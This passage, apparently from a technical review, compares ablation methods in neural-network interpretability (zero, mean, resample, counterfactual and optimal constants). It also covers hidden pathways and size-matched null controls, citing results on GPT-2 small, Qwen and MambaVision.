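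Whether that loss counts as real damage depends on what the researcher is asking. Li and Janson define deletion as the loss of information about the particular input. A constant carries no such information, so by their definition the extra 100 is spoofing. A researcher asking whether the network needs the constant contribution would count it as real damage.

### What each method removes and inserts

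| Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves | What it may insert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component adds | Nothing | A value far outside the component's usual range |
| Mean | Whatever varies across the dataset | The average contribution | A compromise value that no input produces |
| Resample | Information about this input | Whatever all inputs in the dataset share | Information about a different input |
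| Counterfactual | Whatever differs between two matched inputs | Everything the two inputs share | The matched input's details, such as its names |
| Optimal constant | Information about this input | Whatever one constant can supply | A weak signal, if every possible value carries one |

**Zero.** *g* is an extreme case of a common problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a network's components, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) derives the special condition under which it would be. Setting a component to zero does little harm where its values cluster around zero. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) plotted the activations of attention neurons in RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words. Most, but not all, were centred on zero. *Artificial Aphasias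 in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports a similar check on weights. Replacing damaged weights in a small Gemma 3 model with the mean of their matrix had almost the same effect as zeroing them, because that mean was tiny compared with the weights.

Training with dropout can also make zero a neutral replacement value. Dropout zeroes random parts of a network at each training step, so later layers learn to work with missing inputs. Li and Janson accept that zero ablation would accurately measure the effect of deleting a component in a network trained this way, but they add that dropout also encourages the network to spread the same computation over many components, which makes it harder to say what any one of them does.

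**Mean ablation** keeps the component's steady contribution, but it may put the component in a state it never enters. Pochinkov and colleagues show a neuron in RoBERTa whose values form two separate peaks, and the average of two such peaks can fall in the gap between them. This does not matter in the linear calculation above, because the mean is the constant that does the least damage. Li and Janson note that this result depends on linearity, and that the mean can be an arbitrarily poor substitute in a strongly nonlinear network.

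In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed growing numbers of feature maps from image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. (A feature map is the grid of values that one filter produces as it scans an image.) Setting the maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean, so the team used zero for its other experiments. This is probably because the networks used ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Zero is therefore an ordinary value that means the unit's feature is absent, while the mean signals that the feature is faintly present everywhere. The result does not carry over to attention heads, whose outputs do not pass through a ReLU.

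A mean can also retain information about the input. Researchers usually average a head's output separately at each position in the text. If only one prompt in the dataset is long enough to reach a position, the average there is that prompt's activation. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling the later positions.

Resampling replaces a component's value with one it produced on another input, so the new value carries that input's details. The IOI dataset contains sentences with quite different structures. One might begin "Friends Alice and Bob found a bone at the store", and another "Then, Charlie and David had a long argument". If a researcher takes activations from the second sentence and inserts them at the same positions in the first, the inserted activations carry information about different words as well as different people. Li and Janson compared IOI with a task in which the model completes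 "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" with a later year. All the prompts in that task share one template, so they differ only in the subject and the years. Resampling did relatively little damage on that task and relatively much on IOI.

Pochinkov and colleagues tested how much such details can matter, using more disruptive replacements. They ablated random sets of attention neurons in four models, with values resampled from random characters, random tokens or generated text. They also tried peak ablation, which sets each neuron to its most common value. The table gives the accuracy of two of the models in predicting a hidden or next token.

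| Replacement | Mistral 7B, 50% of neurons | RoBERTa, 90% of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 60.1% | 73.0% |
| Most common value | 51.3% | 6.4% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 10.5% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 11.2% |
| Resampled (three versions) | 17.9–27.0% | 2.3–7.6% |

No simple rule for choosing the replacement value was best in every case. In Mistral, the choice between a constant and a resampled value mattered far more than the choice of constant. In RoBERTa, replacing neurons' activations with their most common value did worse than replacing them with zero once 90% of the neurons were ablated. In an image model, the three constants did not differ significantly.

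**Counterfactual.** Matching the two inputs closely avoids most of these contradictions. In IOI only the names differ, so nearly all the information in the replacement is still true of the original input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also argues that counterfactual replacement only gives a component values that it would actually take.

A natural replacement value can still mislead, because it supplies specific other names, whereas pure deletion would supply none. The method may also remove too little, because the replacement depends on the original input and can contain information that helps with the task. Many behaviours also have no suitable pairs of prompts. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The word "not" shifts everything after it by one position,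 so copying activations position by position would replace the activation at "city" with the one at "a".

### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson start from a precise question: what is the best the model could have done on the task without this component? They call a method a total ablation if the replacement value is independent of the input. Zero, mean and resample ablation all qualify, and counterfactual ablation does not. For any fixed value *a*, let

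*D*(*a*) = the average over inputs *x* of loss( *M*(*x* | do(*A* := *a*)), *M*(*x*) )

where *M* is the model's output and the loss measures how far the ablated output is from the original. With KL divergence as the loss, the intact model scores zero, so *D*(*a*) is the whole gap that the ablation causes. Optimal ablation uses the constant *a*\* that makes *D*(*a*) as small as possible.

No total ablation can have a smaller gap, and the proof takes only a few steps. Any total ablation picks its replacement *R* from some distribution that does not depend on the input. Zero and mean ablation always pick the same value, and resampling picks a different one each time. Because *R* is independent of the input, knowing that *R* equals *a* reveals nothing about which inputs the model is processing, so the average damage in those cases is *D*(*a*). The method's overall gap is therefore the average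 of *D*(*R*) over its picks. Every *D*(*R*) is at least *D*(*a*\*), and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value it could include. Hence

gap of any total ablation = average of *D*(*R*) ≥ *D*(*a*\*) = gap of optimal ablation.

The proof fails for counterfactual ablation, because its replacement depends on the input.

Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing for the same reason. Every total ablation removes all of the component's information about the input, so if zeroing a head does more damage than replacing its output with the best constant, the extra damage must come from the value the researcher put in.

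Li and Janson measured this excess for the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They found each replacement constant by starting from the mean and adjusting it step by step to reduce the loss.

| Replacement | Average gap (KL divergence) | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
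| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By this accounting, spoofing caused about nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing, four-fifths of the damage from resampling and two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation for the median component. The first half of premise 2 therefore largely fails for typical measurements on the field's most studied task.

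Counterfactual ablation looks close to optimal ablation in the third column, but its average gap is more than eight times as large, so the two methods must differ greatly on a few components. These may well be the components that handle names, because a counterfactual inserts the wrong names, while a constant can avoid naming anyone.

The choice of replacement changes how components rank in importance as well as the sizes of their effects. Zero ablation's ranking agrees with counterfactual ablation's much less than the other methods' rankings do. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found a similar dependence when it ranked heads by their single-ablation effects to find the name movers' backup heads in GPT-2 small. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.60 with zeroing, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with the mean.

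Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing can remain under optimal ablation. If a component always carries strong and exact information about the input, every possible value may indicate a particular input, so that no constant can represent uncertainty. The optimal gap would then still overestimate the effect of deletion.

The gap could also understate it, because the least damaging constant may activate a route that the network does not normally use for the task. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many idle mechanisms in reserve would waste capacity. GPT-2 small's backup heads are a reason for some caution, since they do little of the copying until the name movers are removed.

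Li and Janson also concede that "importance" has no exact definition, so no proof can establish that theirs is the right measure of it. Their theorem shows that the optimal gap is the smallest, but treating the smallest gap as the true loss requires a further argument. That argument is more persuasive for a researcher who wants to know whether a component supplies information about the input than for one who wants to know what the network needs in order to work. Optimal ablation gives *g* a gap of zero because the constant 1 replaces it perfectly.

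### Replacing everything outside a circuit

Researchers often test a circuit by keeping its components and replacing all the others. If the remaining network still behaves like the full model, they call the circuit faithful. These tests replace far more of the network than ablating a single component does, so the choice of replacement value can affect the result more.

The IOI circuit is a case in point. Wang and colleagues originally reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. They had replaced the outputs of other heads with means, and had distinguished between positions in the sentence. Miller and colleagues varied these choices one at a time:

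- Resampled values gave systematically lower scores than means, although the difference was statistically significant only when the team replaced whole outputs and not individual connections.
- Replacing connections instead of outputs gave much higher scores. With specific positions, which is the version closest to the hypothesis that Wang and colleagues proposed, the median was well over 100%.
- Ignoring positions lowered the scores.
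- Computing the mean from more sentences raised them.

Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit assigned a higher probability to the wrong name than to the correct one. Miller and colleagues suggest that with different choices, the original researchers would have been much less confident in the circuit and might have included different connections.

Miller and colleagues also found a case in which two ablation methods disagree about a network whose algorithm is known in advance. The network is a small transformer that a tool called Tracr compiled from a program, and it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys that information, so a researcher who uses zeros must include the connection in the circuit. Resampling replaces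 the positions with identical ones, so a researcher who resamples can leave it out. An earlier study had marked automatic search methods as imperfect because they resampled while the answer key assumed zeros. When Miller and colleagues matched the answer key to the method, all three search methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation for researchers who want to include whatever makes the model expect a name, and mean ablation for those who want only the choice between names. The steady contribution of 10 in the linear calculation is ambiguous in the same way.

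Li and Janson offered evidence that optimal ablation gives fairer scores, as intended. Under optimal ablation, the best automatically found circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand. Under the other methods, automatic circuits had 84–85% less loss than the handmade circuit, even though they were smaller. Li and Janson reason that the handmade circuit arguably contains the important components, so a method that scores it badly is probably measuring spoofing.

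Later work weakens the assumption behind this argument. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the same 26 heads in two ways. The first was the usual comparison of the circuit's logit difference with the model's, where 1 is a perfect match. The second measured how often the circuit picks the wrong name on prompts where GPT-2 small does.

| Replacement outside the circuit | Logit difference score | Share of the model's errors reproduced |
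|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.956 | 15.2% |
| Optimal constant | 0.906 | 10.0% |
| Resample | 0.644 | 40.6% |

The optimal constants reproduced the fewest errors. Zhang and colleagues then restored some of the heads the circuit had left out, at particular positions, and replaced the rest with their means. On new prompts, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the prompts the model gets right fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The omitted heads therefore carry information that affects the model's choice of name, and replacing them with a well-chosen constant hides the omission. A small gap under optimal ablation shows that a component's information matters little to the average loss on a dataset, but that information may still matter on the less common prompts where the model makes errors.

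Even so, a circuit built with one ablation method can fail completely under another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used counterfactual values to find circuits that complete the documentation of a Python function. Under mean ablation, two of the circuits, in models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families, scored 0.00, while a third, in another Llama 3.2 model, still scored 0.92. The results across the paper's experiments are consistent with circuits being more sensitive to the ablation method when more connections are replaced.

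*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) tested circuits in one model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, where a circuit is the set of neurons and attention channels that contribute most to a given prediction. Replacing the circuit with zeros changed the prediction in 81% of cases, compared with 74% for means and 75% for resampled values. Keeping only the circuit and replacing everything else preserved the prediction in 33%, 5% and 3% of cases respectively. Zeros preserved the most predictions for a reason unrelated to the circuit. Much of what the model writes at a position lowers the predicted token's score, and zeroing everything outside the circuit removes that effect.

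The choice of replacement can matter even when researchers ablate only a few components, despite the agreement among the three removal figures. Li and Janson's largest differences came from replacing one component at a time. They measured how far the probabilities moved, which can vary by a large factor without changing the top prediction. Oskin removed whole sets of components, selected for their contributions, and recorded only whether the top prediction changed.

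### Choosing a value now

Recent work has not settled on one replacement. Mueller and colleagues compared three replacements for finding circuits, using a fast estimate of the effect of ablating each connection. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuits' average distance from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is best, was 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual values to do best because the test also used them to replace everything outside the circuit, and because this method isolates the exact difference between the paired inputs.

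The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit, so researchers can directly check whether the connections they find are correct. On this model the order reversed, with scores of 0.78 for means, 0.77 for optimal constants and 0.73 for counterfactual values, where 1 is perfect. The differences are small and come from a single model, but they provide no evidence that using counterfactual values identifies the true connections more reliably. The comparison also only partly tests Li and Janson's proposal, because Mueller and colleagues saved computation by learning the constants before searching for circuits, whereas Li and Janson adjusted the constants and the circuit together.

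*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses a stricter test for unimportance. It divides a network's weight matrices into small parts and counts a part as unimportant on an input only if the output stays the same however much of that part the researcher removes. The output must also stay the same when the researcher partially removes any combination of the unimportant parts. This prevents a part from being counted as unimportant just because one particular replacement happened to preserve the output.

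Trying several replacements that would mislead in different ways is the simplest safeguard for a claim that a component is important. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) did this for off-by-one addition, in which a language model sees examples such as "1+1=3" and continues the pattern. The researchers replaced the outputs of a set of attention heads with zeros, with their means on ordinary sums, and with their values on the matching ordinary sum. Each time, the model's accuracy fell to 0% on the off-by-one answers and rose to 100% on the ordinary ones. If the replacement values themselves had caused the damage, we would expect many kinds of wrong answers. All three replacements instead made the model add normally, which is strong evidence that the change came from losing what the heads contributed.

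## Unnatural internal states and hidden pathways

Premise 3 requires the effect of an ablation to run through the computation that the network performs on natural inputs. The premise can fail even when the replacement is a value that the component often takes, because later layers process the component's output together with many others, and the combination may be one that no input produces. Such an off-distribution internal state may activate a neuron that is inactive on all ordinary text, or deactivate one that is usually active.

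### How natural values form an unnatural combination

In the toy network that multiplies two inputs, the relay always equals the unit it copies, so both are +1 or both are −1. If a researcher replaces the relay's value with the one it takes on another pair of inputs, one unit can be +1 while the other is −1, a combination that never occurs naturally even though each value does.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that such combinations are hard to avoid. Suppose that two numbers describe a network's state and that the natural states fill a disc of radius *r*. Measured from the centre, one natural state lies at (*r*, 0) and another at (0, *r*). Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (*r*, *r*), whose distance from the centre is

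√(*r*² + *r*²) = *r*√2

This is about 41% further out than any natural state. Many pairs of states recombine safely, but a researcher who tries enough pairs will eventually produce a state outside the disc. Grant and colleagues show that recombination is always safe only if each number can take any of its values regardless of the others. If the set of states is convex, meaning it has no gaps or dents, it must then be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Components that respond to the same text usually depend on one another, so their joint states are unlikely to fill such a box.

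Grant and colleagues also compared natural and altered states in language models, using three common intervention methods. With each method, the altered states differed from the natural ones by more than the natural baseline. They stress that this does not make conclusions from those methods wrong, because some differences have no consequences.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural states harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. Suppose the next layer multiplies the state *h* by a matrix *W*. Adding any vector *d* for which *Wd* = 0 doesn't change the layer's output, because *W*(*h* + *d*) = *Wh*. If the rest of the network depends only on the sign of a number, changing that number from 2 to 7 also has no effect, even if 7 never occurs naturally alongside the state's other values.

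Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs but can affect the output. Grant and colleagues construct a network that reads four numbers and adds up three units:

*p* = ReLU(0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)

*q* = ReLU(*h*₂ − 0.5)

*s* = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each class has two natural states. A positive total means class A. A researcher tries to turn a class B state into a class A state by adding the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

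| State | *p* | *q* | *s* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B state (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B state (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

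The intervention appears to work because both B states become A. But the first becomes A entirely through *s*, which is inactive in all four natural states, while the second uses *p*, as one of the natural A states does.

The last row shows that an unnatural state can also shut down the normal routes. The average of the two A states contains only what is typical of class A, but the network does not classify it as A because *p* and *q* reach their thresholds without exceeding them and so stay at zero. Mean ablation over a dataset of A inputs would therefore remove the correct answer on every input.

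A hidden change may also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class and a context signal to the network. When the signal is between 0.75 and 1, the network assigns the altered first B state to the third class, which it would never do for a natural input at that signal strength.

They conclude that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. A hidden pathway undermines the claim that the network normally uses a certain direction, but not the claim that a researcher can control the output by changing that direction.

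### A dormant route in a known network

Researchers had already argued over one kind of hidden pathway. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) examines subspace patching, which replaces an activation's value along one direction with its value on another input. The paper's simplest example is a network that turns an input *x* into the three numbers (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output is *x*. The first number is disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant because it could change the output but is always 0. The third supplies the output's value.

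Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher patches in the value for input 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching only the third number gives the same output. The first number, which is disconnected from the output, differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the dormant second number.

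Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the heads that signal the repeated name and the name movers that use this signal, but Wang and colleagues had found that the block contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction along which swapping values changes the output as hypothesized. They measured how much of the logit difference each swap removed. A result above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

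| Place | Learned direction | Only the part that later weights read | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons, layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three interventions have roughly the same effect. In the MLP block, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and swapping the whole activation slightly helps the model. Makelov and colleagues expect to find such misleading directions in any MLP block that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

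In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations will usually vary partly in directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation can also have a disconnected part. In the three-number network, they removed the disconnected part from the direction of the third number, which carries the answer. Patching from 5 into 1 then gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction appeared to fail the test.

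That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the patch gives the full 5. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, because this network has only one output and both directions reduce to the same remainder. The test cannot distinguish them here, though it has more room to do so in GPT-2 small, where an MLP block outputs 768 numbers.

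Wu and colleagues also question the experimental evidence. The MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share the signal, so one that accounts for nearly half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues changed which facts the model recalled by learning a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this training may only produce a direction that returns one particular answer.

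The two groups agree on much of the IOI result. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, swaps in the residual stream produced the predicted name 70% of the time, compared with 4% in the MLP block. The groups also agree that rotating the coordinates of the three-number network makes the misleading direction appear to carry the input, with another direction normally cancelling its contribution. Makelov and colleagues consider such cancellation an unlikely explanation for real MLP blocks. The choice between these descriptions matters little for premise 3. Whether the patch activates a dormant number or disrupts a cancellation, the effect comes from a state that the patch creates and no input produces.

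### Pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful interventions use the wrong route. To create cases where this is known, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. They set each pathway unit's threshold just above the highest input it received on any benchmark prompt, so the pathways were inactive on all those prompts and the models' decisions did not change.

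The models had to choose between "is" and "are", or between "he" and "she" after text such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen replaced an internal state to make the model give the other answer, then switched off the planted pathways. If the answer changed back, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations.

The planted pathways took four forms. Some consisted of new silent units, some drove one existing neuron, and some spread the same drive over 64 neurons. The hardest to detect spread it over 128 neurons and kept each neuron within its natural range, so only their combination was unnatural.

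Measuring how far the altered state lay from natural states mostly failed to identify wrong-mechanism successes. On the pronoun task, the two simplest distance measures scored 0.21–0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking alteration change the decision, while a genuine success may need a larger one.

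This casts doubt on automatic warnings based on distance. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score AI responses, labels a patch pernicious if it has a sizeable effect and the new activation is far from the natural ones in Mahalanobis distance. In Liu and Chen's tests, that measure scored from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model, task and pathway.

Liu and Chen propose a test that uses downstream neurons instead. They record the range of each later MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. They repeat the intervention while holding those neurons within their ranges, and measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears. A variant first moves each layer's activity towards nearby natural patterns. The table gives the range of average scores across the models and tasks.

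| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural state | Holding neurons in range | Moving towards natural patterns first |
|---|---|---|---|
| New silent units | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| One existing neuron | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 neurons, all in range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the first row are partly a result of the test's design, because holding a silent unit at its natural value of zero switches the pathway off. The variant in the last row is a more informative test. It scored 0.73–0.85 on both Pythia models and on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.48 on Qwen's pronoun task and 0.57 on GPT-2's.

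Searching for an effective direction makes the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with any of the first three kinds of pathway, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on the planted route. In GPT-2 small, adding a penalty for unnatural downstream activity reduced this share from 98.5–100% to under 5%. When they also barred DAS from the genuine direction, the penalty made such successes rarer, but 92–100% of the remaining ones still relied mainly on the planted route.

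Unmodified models showed little sign of the problem under standard interventions. Liu and Chen flagged a success if holding neurons in range removed more than the model's typical preference for an answer. They flagged at most 0.8% of successes for any standard method in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, and none in Qwen2.5-7B.

The exceptions came from Qwen2.5-7B when they barred DAS from using both the direction it had originally found and the direction along which natural states varied most. They flagged 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task. Under the same restriction, they flagged none of Pythia-6.9B's 2,232 successes across three tasks. The Qwen cases are only candidates, because nobody knows the true route in an unmodified model, and later layers may react to the clamping itself.

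The low rates could also understate how common wrong-mechanism successes are. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes of the first three kinds but at most 2.6% of those that kept every neuron in range. It also covered only MLP neurons at the final position, so it could miss routes through attention or other positions.

### From chosen answers to damage

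All of these studies concern patching towards a chosen answer, where a hidden pathway can create a false success only by pushing the output towards that answer. Ablation tests whether behaviour deteriorates, which is easier to produce by accident because almost any disturbance can lower a score.

Makelov and colleagues' example of a misleading direction in a network also applies fully to directional ablation. The table uses their network's weights and an input of 5.

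| What the researcher sets to zero | Resulting state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The third number | (5, 0, 0) | 0 |
| The value along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (2.5, −2.5, 5) | 0 |
| The first and second numbers together | (0, 0, 5) | 5 |

Removing the misleading direction destroys the output as thoroughly as removing the number that carries the answer, but removing both numbers the direction is built from doesn't change the output. A large effect from ablating a direction is therefore weak evidence that the direction is a mechanism if ablating the whole component that contains it has no effect.

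Ablating a whole component can be similarly misleading if another component normally cancels it. Grant and colleagues describe a layer that computes *h*₁ − *h*₂ + ½*h*₃ + ½*h*₄. Because *h*₁ and *h*₂ are always equal, only *h*₃ and *h*₄ determine the result. In the state (3, 3, −1, −1), the result is −1, but zeroing *h*₂ makes it 2 and reverses the decision. Zeroing *h*₁ and *h*₂ together changes nothing. The large effect of zeroing *h*₂ alone correctly shows that it offsets *h*₁, but does not show that it helps choose the answer. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

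Liu and Chen's highest rates do not apply to ablation, because they come from a search that can find hidden pathways, while zero and mean ablation use fixed values that nobody has optimised to produce an effect. Their results for full patches are the most relevant. A full patch replaces the whole residual stream at one position with its value on a matched prompt, which is the same operation as counterfactual ablation. Liu and Chen flagged none of the successful full patches in any unmodified model.

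Even that result doesn't cover damage caused by pathways becoming inactive. In the three-unit network above, replacing an A state with the average of the A states sets all three units to zero, the same values they have in a natural B state. Holding the units within their natural range for B would change nothing, so Liu and Chen's test would not detect a problem. An ablation can therefore create an unnatural state and still produce activations in later layers that are normal for the wrong answer.

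The general point about combinations does carry over, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a way to measure its consequences. Counterfactual ablation changes one component and leaves everything that bypasses it on the original input. They compare its effect with that of the reverse experiment, which restores the component's original value while the rest of the network processes the other input. If *M* and *B* are the original values of the component and its bypass, and *M*′ and *B*′ are their values on the other input, the difference between the effects is

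[*Y*(*M*, *B*) − *Y*(*M*′, *B*)] − [*Y*(*M*, *B*′) − *Y*(*M*′, *B*′)]

This interaction is zero if the two contributions add up in the output. Otherwise, its maximum size grows with how much the component and the bypass change between inputs, and with the curvature of later layers. In GPT-2 small, the two experiments ranked attention heads similarly on IOI when the inputs differed only by a swap of the names, with a correlation of 0.919. With unrelated names the correlation fell to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium to 0.15. Two components that naturally work only together also produce an interaction, so an interaction does not prove that a hidden pathway is active. But closely matched inputs limit how much the ablation effect depends on mixing two different runs.

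Replacing many connections at once makes unnatural combinations of activations more likely. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested circuits by replacing 71–95% of the connections in a model. In models with at least 410 million parameters, the circuits' accuracy fell below 0.4% when the replacement values were zeros, but was 14–68% when they were means. The paper attributes the collapse to unnatural activations. But means also preserve steady contributions that the network may need, so the comparison does not show whether the collapse came from unnatural activations or from losing those contributions.

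Comparing the effect with that at a control position is a partial safeguard. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) altered activations in a Gemma 3 model at one token position and at the next. Both changes moved the activations a similar distance from their natural values, but their effects on the model's stated confidence differed markedly. This is good evidence that general disruption does not explain the result. It does not exclude a hidden pathway at the first position, because Liu and Chen found that distance from natural values is a poor guide to which route an intervention uses.

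Trying several replacement values also helps with this problem, because each creates different unnatural states. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated neurons associated with different task domains in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In every comparison, ablating a domain's own neurons reduced accuracy in that domain more than ablating another domain's neurons, whether the researchers used counterfactual values, means or zeros. A hidden pathway could produce this pattern only if it responded similarly to all three replacements.

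## Positions where any disturbance does damage

Replacing a component's output changes the residual stream even when the ablation adds no false information and opens no hidden pathway. At some places in the network, almost any change of the same size may lower performance. Premise 2 fails in that case, because the damage would be much the same whatever the component had computed.

### A disturbance of the same size

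Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separate the two possibilities with a size-matched null. This is a control disturbance of the same size and at the same place as the ablation, but unrelated to what the component computed. The procedure has four steps:

1. Work out the change that mean ablation would make to the component's output, which is the mean output minus the actual output.
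2. Shuffle the numbers in this change among the output's channels, using the same shuffle for every input.
3. Add the shuffled change to the component's actual output and measure how much accuracy falls.
4. Repeat with other shuffles, average the damage, and subtract this average from the damage done by the real ablation.

The content effect is positive if removing what the component computed did more damage than a meaningless change of the same size, and zero if both did equal damage.

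Suppose a component has four channels and mean ablation changes them by (3, 0, −1, 0). One possible shuffle is (0, −1, 0, 3). Both changes have length √10, or about 3.2. If later layers read only the first channel, the real ablation changes what they read by 3 and the shuffled version doesn't change it, so the content effect is large. If later layers react equally to any change of that length, the content effect is zero.

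Shuffling can move large values into channels that normally hold small ones, which may be unusually disruptive. Kousar and Zia therefore added a second null that keeps each value in its channel but randomly reverses signs, as in (−3, 0, −1, 0). This null is weaker because about half of the channels change exactly as they do in the real ablation, so Kousar and Zia used it only as a check.

Kousar and Zia applied the method to MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks, which scan the patches of an image in sequence. The smallest version, MambaVision-T, has six blocks of each type. On all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, removing a single block lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points, and the shuffled changes did nearly the same damage. Pooled over the 12 blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval of [−0.044, +0.016].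 Before the main runs, they had decided to treat an effect as practically zero if its 90% interval lay entirely within 0.10 points of zero.

Removing the block with the largest effect lowered performance by 1.13 points, but shuffled changes at the same place lowered it by 1.29. An ordinary ablation would have been misleading, because it would have made this block look like the most important in the model. Sensitivity also varied greatly between places. Changes of about equal size lowered performance by 0.58 points at one attention block and by 0.08 at one Mamba block.

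The method does find content effects in other models. Kousar and Zia ran it on two image classifiers that use only attention, and real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than their nulls in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. But the nulls also did much of the damage that the real ablations did. At the DeiT-Small layer with the 4.2-point effect, the real ablation did 9.7 points of damage and the null did 5.4. In Swin-T, the most damaging ablation did 6.7 points of damage and its null did 6.3.

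### Adjusting for small effects

MambaVision's small content effects partly reflect how little damage its blocks do. A block whose removal costs 0.1 points cannot have a content effect of 1 point in the positive direction. Kousar and Zia therefore also calculated a content share, which compares the content effects with the damage:

share = √( Σ(*C*² − *v*) / Σ*d*² )

Here *C* is a block's content effect, *v* is the part of *C*² expected from sampling noise, and *d* is the damage from the real ablation. Negative values of *C*² − *v* count as zero. A share of 0 means the nulls reproduce the damage of every block, and a share of 1 means the content effects are as large as the damage.

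| Model | Average damage per block (points) | Largest excess of real over null | Largest excess of null over real | Content share, accuracy | Content share, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
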